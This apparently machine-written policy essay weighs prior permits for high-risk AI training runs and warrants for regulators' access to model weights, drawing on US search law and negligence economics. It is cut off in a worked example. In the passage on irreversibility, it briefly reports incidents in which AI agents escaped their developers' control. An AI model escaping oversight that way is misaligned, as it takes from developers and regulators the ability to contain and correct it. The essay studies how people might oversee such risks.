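# Prior government authorisation for high-risk AI training runs and audit access

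## What would be authorised in advance, and what would only have to be reasonable?

Prior authorisation is permission that the law requires a person or organisation to get from someone else before acting. Drug companies need it before they sell a new medicine, and American police usually need it before they search a house. A proposed two-tier rule for artificial intelligence would require it only for some high-risk training runs and for the more intrusive ways of inspecting a developer's models. The decision-maker would have to be neutral, with no stake in the outcome and independent of both the developer and the officials who investigate it. Everything else that developers and officials do would only have to be reasonable, and they would not need permission beforehand.

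The rule concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because nobody can reliably predict which model will be able to help design a biological weapon or evade human control. Many of the precautions the paper proposes therefore apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The case for requiring permission first starts from that uncertainty, but so does its main difficulty, since the decision-maker has to rule on a model that does not exist yet.

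### One laboratory and two requests

A laboratory that has built a large language model might want to train it further with a long course of reinforcement learning. The model would attempt many thousands of tasks, some of them in computer security, and the training software would adjust it towards whatever succeeds. Meanwhile, a regulator might have doubts about the laboratory's previous model, which is already on sale, and want to examine its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model with or without the laboratory's safeguards.

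Under the two-tier rule, the laboratory and the regulator each need prior approval for some actions. The laboratory must apply for a permit and cannot start a high-risk training run until the decision-maker grants it. The regulator must apply for a warrant to examine the model's weights, stating which weights it wants, where it will examine them and why. The laboratory may refuse access until the regulator has the warrant. Without approval, the laboratory can still train a small model to sort customer emails, and the regulator can still read the laboratory's published safety documents and send it written questions.

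The regulator's half of the example is plausible. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would require developers of advanced AI systems to give the Secretary of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, according to the summary on the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. The text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Under the two-tier rule, a neutral decision-maker would have to approve such a request before the developer handed over the weights.

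### From pre-training to release

In pre-training, the developer starts with a network whose numerical settings, called weights, are random, and has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a vast body of text. After each batch of predictions, the computer adjusts the weights to make the next ones slightly better. The resulting model has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both stages count as training runs because both change the weights, and a laboratory may put one pre-trained model through several rounds of reinforcement learning.

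Internal use comes next, when the laboratory's staff and automated agents work with a model that outsiders cannot yet access. The last stage is release, in which the developer can either offer the model through a website or programming interface while keeping the weights on its own machines, or publish the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone can download and alter them, and the developer cannot withdraw them. The stages overlap, and a laboratory may well be using a model internally while still training it.

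*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the process differently, into hardware, training and deployment, and sketches a licence for each. Microsoft would need one for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith's reason for not waiting until deployment still holds: a rival country can steal a model from a badly secured cluster, and a deployment licence comes too late to prevent that.

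His scheme does not treat internal use separately, though legislators had begun to cover it by 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A reworked version, which Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, would require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement and have it audited. Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build their own successors while people do little of the work. Because this happens inside the laboratory, a rule that applied only from release would cover it late or not at all.

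An audit is an outsider's examination of a developer's conduct or models against some standard. Auditors may see only documents, or they may also be allowed to question the model, read the laboratory's internal records, or handle the weights themselves. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, defines an AI model as its set of weights, so by that definition an auditor who takes away a copy of the weights has taken the model. Still, there is pressure to give auditors access to more than documents. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every frontier developer, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

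It also matters who sends the auditor. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill, circulated by the AI developer Anthropic, under which laboratories could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. When a laboratory invites an auditor in, a contract sets what the auditor may see. The question of a warrant arises when the state, or someone acting for it, demands access that the laboratory does not want to give.

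### A permit restrains the developer, a warrant restrains the state

A permit for a training run and a warrant for an inspection are both prior authorisations, but they place the delay and the burden of persuasion on different parties. A developer that needs a permit cannot start its run until it has shown that the run is safe enough. When inspectors need a warrant, the government has to wait, and an official must show that the search is justified before they can enter the laboratory.

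Permits and warrants also protect different people. A permit protects the public, who would be harmed by a dangerous model and never agreed to the risk. A warrant protects the developer, whose weights and training methods are valuable trade secrets, and the developer's users, whose conversations may be in the records an inspector wants to read. Because a warrant is limited to a stated place and purpose, an inspector authorised to test the old model's weights cannot also read users' conversations.

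The proposal covers both high-risk training runs and audit access because both are hard to undo, and a court that rules afterwards can punish the act but not reverse it. This is clearest for model weights. A judge can order an inspector to return a copy, but the order does not help if the copy has already leaked, and a leak from a government office does the same damage as a leak from the laboratory.

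The irreversibility argument is weaker than it looks for training runs, because a developer can delete a model that turns out badly. It cannot reverse a theft of the weights during the run, or an action the model takes during the run on computers outside the laboratory. The second possibility is no longer speculative, since CNA reported in October 2026 on recent security incidents in which AI agents, software that operates without constant human supervision, had escaped their developers' control. But the argument supports requiring a permit only for runs in which one of these things could plausibly happen, rather than for every large run.

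Apart from that shared concern, warrants and permits have different justifications. Warrants are a response to distrust of officials, who can compel people and may search too widely or for the wrong motives. People who favour permits distrust developers, who collect the gains from a risky run while strangers carry much of the risk. Someone can hold either view without the other. A civil libertarian may want a judge to approve every inspection and also consider licensing computation an outrage. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a bill with the opposite combination, a permit but no warrant. According to his report, the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issue credentials for work on "advanced" AI, and would give its secretary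 complete access to laboratories' digital and physical infrastructure.

A permit system can also undermine the protection that a warrant is supposed to give. In the example, the regulator probably wants the old model's weights in order to judge the new run. If the same office grants the permits, it hardly needs a warrant, because it can delay the application until the laboratory agrees to hand over the weights. This is a good reason to insist that the decision-maker be separate from the investigators.

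### Two meanings of "reasonable"

The lower tier is ambiguous because "reasonable" is a term of art in two largely unrelated bodies of law.

The word "reasonable", as applied to officials, comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". In reasonableness review, a court looks at what the officials did and how far they intruded, and asks whether the circumstances justified it. If not, the court may strike down the officials' demand or keep them from using what they found.

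Applied to developers, "reasonable" comes from negligence law, where it sets a standard of care. A court asks, usually after someone has been hurt, whether the developer took the precautions a careful developer would have taken. If it didn't, it pays damages. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted this kind of duty of care for AI firms, together with a government power to block unsafe models.

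Whether a laboratory took reasonable care and whether a regulator's demand is reasonable are separate questions. If a laboratory skipped an obvious security check and the regulator responded by demanding every email its staff had sent in five years, the laboratory would have been careless and the demand would still be unreasonable. A laboratory with a spotless record, meanwhile, may have to accept a modest, well-founded inspection. "Everything else only has to be reasonable" is therefore two rules, and evidence that negligence law works badly for AI (for example, because the harms are too large to pay for) is not evidence about whether courts are good at policing inspectors.

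### The ladder of controls on developers

A permit is one of several ways to control what a developer does. In order of severity:

1. Liability leaves the developer free to act and makes it pay for harm afterwards. The AI Agent Accountability Act, one of the bills that Crowell & Moring list, would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents.
2. Notification obliges the developer to tell the regulator what it is doing, without waiting for an answer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to reporting requirements for next-generation models, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.
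3. Notification with a waiting period adds a pause, during which the regulator can look and object. The nearest American example is voluntary: under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. A permit turns the default round, so that the act is unlawful until someone approves it. The framework in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems. A permit for training would apply the same default earlier.
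5. A ban leaves nothing to apply for. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose that no person or entity may develop or deploy superintelligent AI.

The biggest change is from a waiting period to a permit. If a short-staffed regulator misses its deadline under a waiting period, it loses its chance to object and the developer goes ahead. Under a permit, the developer cannot proceed until the regulator approves. Proposals can also combine these requirements. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence, pause the development of other advanced systems until a new department has written its rules, and then require approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Wilkins instead describes the approval requirement as covering work on advanced AI in general.

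Emergency orders differ from prior authorisation because they interrupt an act that has already begun. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue one on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft would instead have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge for one. The judge would be a neutral decision-maker, but the government would still have to act first, by asking for a stop. Under the two-tier rule, the developer has to seek authorisation before starting any run on a short list, and the rest of development is subject only to a duty of reasonable care.

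### The law in December 2026

The laboratory in the example could start its run today without a federal permit, because no US federal statute requires one to train a model. Congress had not passed a federal AI law when CNA reported on Anthropic's draft in October. On 4 December, AP reported that several bills and discussion drafts were circulating, with no clear consensus on what might become law. The accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary.

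Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or permitting requirement. This does not prohibit such a requirement, so Congress could still create one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and leaves it to Congress to consider whether testing before release should become compulsory.

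Practice is less clear than the statutes. The administration has not published the framework that grew out of its policy, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) already describes it as de facto licensing. According to CNA, the government also forced Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The suspension concerned access to existing models and did not create a permit for training. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

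## How does search law divide the work between warrants and reasonableness?

A federal permit for training an AI model would be new, but American judges have been deciding when the government must get permission before searching since the Fourth Amendment took effect in 1791. The two-tier rule takes both its warrants and its fallback standard of "reasonable" official conduct from their decisions. Those decisions are less orderly than the proposal suggests, and judges and scholars still disagree about whether a search normally requires a warrant or whether a warrant is only one way to show that the search was justified.

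The disagreement starts with the text of the Fourth Amendment, a single sentence with two clauses. The reasonableness clause protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". The warrant clause adds that "no Warrants shall issue but upon probable cause", supported by an oath, and requires a particular description of the place to search and the things to seize. The drafters joined the clauses with "and" but did not specify whether a search without a warrant is unreasonable for that reason alone.

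### The warrant rule and Amar's attack on it

The Supreme Court has usually presumed that a search without a warrant is unreasonable. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), police in Seattle smelled burning opium outside a hotel room and went in without a warrant. They found opium, and the Court accepted that a magistrate might well have issued a warrant based on the smell. It reversed the conviction anyway, because the decision belonged to "a neutral and detached magistrate" and not to the officers investigating the crime. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth to record a gambler's calls. They had good grounds and took care to record only him. The Court objected that the agents had imposed this restraint on themselves, and held that a search without prior judicial approval is unreasonable in itself, apart from a few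 well-defined exceptions. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan stated the rule less strictly, writing that reasonableness "generally requires" a warrant when officials look for evidence of a crime.

Akhil Amar, a constitutional scholar at Yale, attacked the presumption in *Fourth Amendment First Principles* (1994). He pointed out that the warrant clause restricts warrants and never requires one, and argued that the founders limited warrants because they feared them. In the eighteenth century, a householder whose home an officer had ransacked could sue for trespass, and a jury would decide whether the officer had gone too far. A valid warrant gave the officer a defence that could keep the case from the jury, and he could obtain one beforehand from a judge who heard only the officer's side and might owe his post to the Crown. Amar added that practice has never followed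 a universal warrant rule. The first Congress let customs officers search ships without warrants, and modern courts allow warrantless searches at borders, during arrests and in emergencies. He wanted judges and juries to ask directly whether a search was reasonable, and the government to pay damages when it was not.

Thomas Davies responded to the historical argument in *Recovering the Original Fourth Amendment* (1999). He argued that founding-era constables had very little power to enter a house on their own authority, so the realistic threat was the general warrant, which let its holder search more or less where he liked. The drafters banned general warrants, and their silence about warrantless searches is little evidence of what they would have thought of a modern police force. Carol Steiker had already objected in *Second Thoughts About First Principles* (1994) that professional police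 forces did not exist in 1791 and that juries do little to protect people they dislike. Tracey Maclin thought that the founders mainly feared officers' unchecked discretion, and that a reasonableness test alone leaves too much of it in place.

Davies's reply weakens Amar's argument most, because without the inference from silence, the text Amar relies on shows only that warrants have conditions. The reply does not establish that every search needs a warrant, but the Court does not apply that rule either. The better argument for requiring approval before a search has little to do with what the Fourth Amendment meant in 1791. A judge who reviews a search afterwards already knows what the officers found, and it is hard to call a search unreasonable when it turned up a stolen gun. People whose homes were searched and yielded nothing rarely reach a courtroom. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in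 *Chatrie* that a search is "good or bad when it starts", and having judges decide before the search is the surest way to hold them to that principle.

### What each part of a warrant prevents

Warrants must come from a neutral decision-maker so that investigators cannot approve their own searches. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the state's attorney general was leading a murder investigation and would later prosecute the case. He also signed the warrant to search the suspect's car, which state law let him do as a justice of the peace. The Supreme Court held the warrant invalid without deciding whether he had probable cause. A neutral decision-maker need not be a judge or even a lawyer. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Court let municipal court clerks issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances because they were independent of the police and able to judge probable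 cause. Making that judgment would be much harder for a request to examine a model's weights than for a breach of a city ordinance.

The oath discourages officers from inventing grounds for a search, because those who do commit perjury and may lose the evidence. The probable cause requirement rules out searches on a hunch. The magistrate must find a "fair probability" that the place holds the materials officers want, and that those materials will help them catch or convict someone.

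Particularity, the limit to a stated place and purpose, stops officers who are looking for a stolen television from reading the owner's letters. The written application records the officers' reasons before the search, so they cannot use what they find to justify it afterwards. The person at the door can also read the warrant instead of having to take the officer's word for his authority and its limits.

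This list does not include a chance for the suspect to contest the warrant before it is issued. Magistrates normally hear only the government, since a suspect with notice could destroy the evidence. The suspect's protection at this stage therefore depends on the magistrate's willingness to question the government's unopposed account.

### Inspections without suspicion

A warrant designed for criminal investigations is poorly suited to a housing inspection where nobody suspects the occupant of anything. *Johnson v. Smith* (Hartz, 2024), a federal appeals court opinion about dog kennels, traces how the Supreme Court dealt with this problem, beginning with *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). Roland Camara lived on the ground floor of a San Francisco apartment building, apparently in breach of its occupancy permit. He refused several times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city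 prosecuted him.

Eight years before *Camara*, the Court had allowed health inspections without warrants. It reversed itself in *Camara*, calling it "surely anomalous" to protect people and their property fully only when the police suspect them of a crime, as Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* recounts. But requiring ordinary probable cause would have ended routine inspections, because an inspector has no particular reason to think that the wiring behind one tenant's wall is faulty. The Court therefore required a warrant but let inspectors obtain one with a weaker showing than ordinary probable cause.

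It did so by weighing the need for the search against the invasion of privacy. Several things favoured the city. The public had long accepted such inspections, and no other method seemed likely to find dangerous conditions inside buildings. An inspector who checks the wiring also learns little about the tenant's life and is not looking for evidence of crime. The Court therefore approved the administrative warrant, which a judge may issue if the building falls within a reasonable inspection plan. The plan can rest on the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the whole area, and the inspector needs no evidence about the particular dwelling. In *See v. City of Seattle*, a companion case about a locked warehouse, the Court applied the same rule to businesses.

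*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied the warrant requirement to a federal programme that covered nearly every employer. A workplace-safety inspector who had received no complaint about an electrical and plumbing business asked to see its working areas, and the manager turned him away. The government argued that a firm could hide its violations while the inspector went for a warrant. The Court replied that a judge can issue one without telling the firm, and that most firms would let the inspector in anyway. The majority objected that the statute gave field inspectors "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when. With a warrant, a neutral officer would have checked the visit against a plan with "specific neutral criteria".

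Justice John Paul Stevens and two colleagues dissented on grounds close to those Amar later developed. They thought that the reasonableness clause should govern inspections, and that the majority was diluting the warrant clause to apply it. The text supports their objection, because it requires probable cause for every warrant, and a certificate that a factory is due for inspection is not probable cause in any ordinary sense. The administrative warrant makes more sense as a control on how officials choose their targets. An inspector with a grudge will struggle to get one, so the requirement has some value even if the judge seldom has a reason to refuse.

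### Closely regulated industries

For some businesses the Court does not require even this weaker warrant. In *Colonnade Catering* (1970), federal agents broke the lock on a caterer's liquor storeroom. The Court held that Congress could authorise warrantless inspections of the liquor trade, which it had done as early as 1791. But the agents still lost, because the statute only let them have the caterer fined for refusing entry and did not authorise them to break in.

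Two years later, in *United States v. Biswell*, the justices extended the exception to gun dealers, who lacked that long history of regulation. They reasoned that inspections had to be a surprise because a dealer can move an illegal gun in minutes, and that dealers chose to take a federal licence knowing that inspections came with it. *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) extended the exception to mines and quarries. The mining statute required inspectors to check underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, against published standards. If refused entry, they had to go to court instead of forcing their way in. A quarry operator objected that federal regulation of quarries was recent. The Court answered that a test based only on history would have "absurd results", because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant.

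*New York v. Burger* (1987) turned these cases into a test. A court first asks whether the industry is closely regulated. If it is, a scheme of warrantless inspection must still satisfy three conditions:

1. A substantial government interest lies behind the regulation.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute is certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant, which means that it tells owners what to expect, defines the scope of the search and limits the inspectors' discretion.

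*Burger* also showed how far the exception could reach. Police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars and left with evidence for a stolen-property prosecution. New York's inspection provision had been in force for only three years, but the Court linked the trade to the much older regulation of junk shops and noted similar statutes in 38 other states. It held that a state may use both inspections and criminal penalties against car theft. If police can search for stolen goods on an inspector's authority, the line between a regulatory and a criminal search depends heavily on how a legislature labels its statute.

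### Demands for documents

Officials who want records can often order the company to hand them over without entering its premises. The Court set a weak test for such orders in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), after the Federal Trade Commission had told salt producers to report on how they were complying with an order against price-fixing. A demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing and may simply want assurance that the company is obeying the law.

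The test is tolerable partly because officials do not search through the company's files. The company finds the documents itself and can withhold anything the order does not cover. It can also usually object before it is penalised for refusing, because the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand if the company resists.

A Los Angeles ordinance lacked that second safeguard. It required hotels to keep guest details and show them to any police officer on demand, and an operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck the provision down. It held that a hotel must have the chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it faces a penalty, which is called pre-compliance review. The Court expected few hotels to request this review, and officers who feared tampering could guard the register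 until a judge had ruled.

The city also argued that hotels fell within the *Burger* exception. As Justia notes, the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. The Court declined to add hotels because licences, taxes and sanitary rules are common to many businesses, and hotels pose no inherent danger to the public.

Pre-compliance review and a warrant both put a neutral person between the official and the target. A business that invokes pre-compliance review can contest the demand before complying, whereas a business subject to a warrant learns of the search when officials arrive. For records that a company cannot easily destroy, pre-compliance review is less work for the state, which needs a judge only when someone objects, and it is arguably fairer.

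### Recent cases at the edges

Kansas inspects dog kennels without a warrant or notice. Scott Johnson, who trains bird dogs on the homestead he shares with his wife, faced a $200 fee whenever nobody could open the premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. A trial court dismissed the couple's Fourth Amendment claim, but Hartz and two colleagues revived it in 2024. They refused to count the challenged inspection rule as evidence that kennels are closely regulated, because a legislature could then exempt any industry from the warrant requirement by ordering inspections. They also considered training kennels separately from breeders and pet shops. Of the 34 states that regulate pet businesses, only nine appeared to allow routine surprise inspections of kennels like Johnson's.

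The judges also wanted evidence from practice that warrantless inspections were necessary because warrants would not work. Kansas had argued that owners would conceal violations while inspectors obtained a warrant, but a mistreated dog would not recover in that time. The state may still produce such evidence, because the court ruled only on whether the case could go ahead. Courts of appeals disagree about how much an industry's danger matters. Three circuits treat it as one factor among several, while another seems to treat it as a requirement.

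Kansas treated acceptance of a kennel licence as consent to inspection. The court also revived the claim that the state had unlawfully made the licence depend on giving up a constitutional right. If that claim succeeds, a regulator could not avoid the question of whether inspections need a warrant by writing consent into the permit.

In Texas, immigration agents sought an administrative warrant for something close to a criminal search. They wanted to search locked rooms at a business and seize workers without legal status. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused on 27 May 2025, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. An appeals court had approved a similar raid on a restaurant in 1981, when employers faced no penalty for hiring workers without legal status. Congress added civil and criminal penalties in 1986, and Edison concluded that this kind of search had become "inherently criminal".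 He also objected that the agents wanted to look anywhere for anyone, and held that an administrative warrant cannot authorise the seizure of people.

Edison's reasoning is in tension with *Burger*, where an inspection did not become a criminal search just because it could lead to prosecution. The cases can be reconciled, since New York had a detailed statute for one closely regulated trade and the immigration agents had nothing comparable. But many regulatory statutes carry criminal penalties, and a court that followed Edison closely would require full probable cause for many inspections that now need much less.

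*Chatrie* began with the robbery of a Virginia credit union in 2019. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a given time. Google first gave them anonymous locations for 19 phones within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. It then gave them two hours of movements for nine of those phones, inside and outside that radius, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining the data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and Google held the records. The Court sent the case back to the court of appeals to decide whether the warrant was valid.

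The ruling narrows *Morton Salt*. The majority rejected Justice Samuel Alito's arguments, in dissent, that orders to produce documents were historically not searches and that customers have no Fourth Amendment rights in a company's files. It compared location histories to emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. An official can still use the weak test for documents to get a company's own accounts, but that test may not be enough to get its users' private records.

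Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have gone on to find the search unlawful. The magistrate had approved all three steps at the outset, and the warrant gave the officers no criteria for choosing whose data to pursue. They first asked for the fuller data on all 19 phones and cut the list only because Google insisted, so Google did the checking that a magistrate should have done. When an investigation proceeds in stages, a single approval at the start may leave the most intrusive choices to the investigators.

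The case also lends some support to Amar. The trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Supreme Court left that issue open, though Alito put Chatrie's chances of suppressing the evidence at virtually zero. In Amar's account, eighteenth-century officials used warrants to keep juries from judging them. A modern warrant can similarly protect the prosecution's evidence, even when the magistrate should not have signed it.

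### Which intrusions need review first

*Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) shows how the rule for entering the same building changes with the urgency and purpose of the entry. Firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant because the entry is urgent. Officials who come back later to find the cause need an administrative warrant. Once they have probable cause to believe the fire was arson and want more evidence for a prosecution, they need a criminal warrant, which is the strictest form of prior review.

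The most consistent consideration across the inspection cases is how much choice the official has. The workplace-safety inspectors in *Barlow's* and the police in *Patel* could pick any target at any time, and they lost. The mining inspectors won because Congress had already fixed how often they would come and what they would look for, which left little for a judge to add. Arguing that surprise is essential helps officials less than they tend to assume, because a judge can issue a warrant in secret. The argument succeeds where evidence disappears quickly and routinely, as with guns and stolen car parts.

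Courts also judge searches by reasonableness alone in some relationships, such as when schools search pupils or public employers search their employees' offices. They reason that these institutions have needs beyond ordinary law enforcement.

Whether a search needs a warrant depends less on how intrusive it is than the two-tier rule would suggest. In *Camara*, a limited intrusion lowered the showing required for a warrant but did not remove the need for one, and in *Chatrie* the Court refused to exempt a search for being brief. A rule that required warrants only for the deepest kinds of audit access would therefore draw a line that the Supreme Court has mostly avoided.

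Businesses in dangerous industries have a weaker claim to the protection of a warrant. Mines lost that protection partly because they are hazardous, and the absence of such hazards was part of why hotels kept it. The Court gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry that might lose it. If a legislature found frontier training dangerous enough to require permits, that finding would also strengthen the argument for inspecting laboratories without a warrant.

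## When is permission in advance better than a duty of reasonable care?

Search law covers only the part of the two-tier rule that binds officials. The other part binds developers, and for each kind of act a legislature has to choose between requiring a permit and imposing a duty of reasonable care. Lawyers and economists worked out most of the reasons for choosing one or the other long before large AI models existed. Those reasons also apply to AI, but they depend partly on the probability of disaster, which nobody can measure.

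### What reasonable care requires

The best-known definition of carelessness is the Hand formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Judge Learned Hand used it in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) to decide whether a barge's owner shared the blame after the barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The man employed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. If a laboratory could spend $2 million to prevent a theft that has a one in a thousand chance of happening and would do $5 billion of damage, the expected loss is $5 million, so it ought to spend the money.

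Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives a general model of the duty of reasonable care in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A developer spends x on care, the probability of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care, x*, minimises x + p(x)h. Beyond x*, another dollar of care reduces expected harm by less than a dollar. If courts set the legal standard at x*, a developer will meet it, because spending less would leave it to pay for any accident and it would already be safe from liability without spending more.

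Shavell also shows that negligence law doesn't limit how often people do something risky. It makes them drive carefully, for example, but not less often. Similarly, a developer that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it ignores the remaining expected harm, p(x*)h, when it decides how many runs to do. A careful laboratory would go ahead with a run that earned it $50 million even if the remaining risk cost everyone else $500 million on average.

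Under a duty of reasonable care, a developer that was careful does not pay for the harm it causes, so the duty may not deter a training run that is too dangerous even when done as carefully as possible. Strict liability could in principle deter such a run, because the developer would pay for the harm however careful it was, but courts mostly reserve it for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. A permit requirement can also prevent the run, if the decision-maker may refuse a permit even when the developer has taken every possible precaution. This is a stronger argument for permits than the common complaint that courts are slow.

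Developers cannot meet a duty of reasonable care just by doing what their competitors do. In March 1928, the tug *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the storm warnings, and few owners in the trade supplied one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. So it is not a complete defence for a laboratory to show that every other laboratory's security was as weak as its own. Custom is still evidence, though, and a judge who knows little about containing AI agents may have little else to rely on.

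### Shavell's four determinants

Shavell had earlier compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He identified four factors that determine which is better: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run. These factors lead to quite different conclusions for a large training run and for an ordinary product decision, such as whether a shop's chatbot may issue refunds without staff approval.

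Differences in knowledge are a clear reason to prefer liability for the chatbot, because the company knows its customers and software and an official would be guessing. They are also a reason to prefer liability for the training run, but a weaker one. A laboratory knows its own code, data and earlier models far better than a regulator does, and a regulator that misunderstands a run may block a safe one or approve a dangerous one with unjustified confidence. But neither can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. The regulator may also know things the laboratory does not, such as intelligence about who is trying to steal model weights, or a near miss that a competitor reported confidentially.

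A judge deciding whether a laboratory's precautions were reasonable would have to learn much of what a permit official needs to know. Shavell points out that a court applying negligence must determine both the right level of care and how much care the injurer took, whereas a court applying strict liability only has to observe the harm. The judge has the advantage of knowing what went wrong, but that knowledge can make a precaution look more obvious than it was.

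The second determinant, a developer's ability to pay for the harm it causes, strongly favours permits for the most dangerous runs. No developer could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and a company has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

Lawsuits are an unreliable threat in both cases. Someone who loses $40 to a faulty chatbot seldom sues, so product companies can get away with small harms to many people. A consumer agency can deal with that through fines, without having to approve every chatbot. The victims of a catastrophe would have every reason to sue, but they might not know which model had helped the attacker or be able to prove that it made a difference.

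Requiring permits for everything would be too expensive to administer, because a permit system incurs costs for every application, including the harmless ones, while a liability system incurs them mainly when there is a dispute. A software company may change its products many times a day, so reviewing each change would be impractical. But only a few laboratories do very large training runs, and a thorough review would add little to the cost of each run.

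The cost of applying for permission also favours incumbents. An application that costs $5 million to prepare is negligible for the largest laboratories but could bankrupt a start-up. Established companies also get to know the officials and help to shape what counts as an acceptable application. Requiring permission for only a narrow set of training runs limits this harm, since a firm that cannot afford the application usually cannot afford the computation either, but the protection weakens as computation gets cheaper.

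Shavell thought existing law broadly followed his four determinants, with liability controlling everyday accidents and regulation controlling serious hazards to health and the environment. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) he argued that the two usually work better together. A regulator makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge, and liability is too weak when injurers are not sued or cannot pay, so each covers some of the other's failures. On that view, a permit should not cancel the duty of reasonable care. A laboratory that learned of a new danger during an approved run would still have to act on it.

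### Rules, standards and permits

A duty of reasonable care also leaves developers unsure what the law requires. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content a court sets afterwards. "Do not drive above 55 miles an hour" is a rule and "do not drive too fast" is a standard. Rules take more work to write because someone has to find the right answer in advance, but standards take more work to apply because drivers have to guess what a court will think and courts have to decide each case afresh.

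Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and similar each time, because the effort of writing one is spread over many cases. Many product decisions are like that. For example, a rule that chatbots must identify themselves as software is easy to write and follow. Frontier training runs are rare and differ from each other, and a detailed rule about them might be out of date before anyone applied it. Kaplow's analysis thus seems to favour a standard for the very runs that the two-tier rule singles out.

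A permit falls between the two categories. The decision-maker can apply a loose standard, such as "safe enough", to a particular run before it starts. Nobody has to write rules for runs that never happen, and the laboratory learns what the law requires while it can still change its plans. The drawback is that every application needs its own expensive judgment, and the decision-maker has no accident to learn from. Requiring a permit is therefore worthwhile only if the judgment is often right and a mistake would do great harm.

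### A worked illustration

The costs and accuracy of a review before a training run can be quantified. The figures here are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of the real risk. If a certain kind of training run has a 0.5% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $500 million per run. A review that would prevent 30% of such cases is therefore worth $150 million per run, minus its costs.

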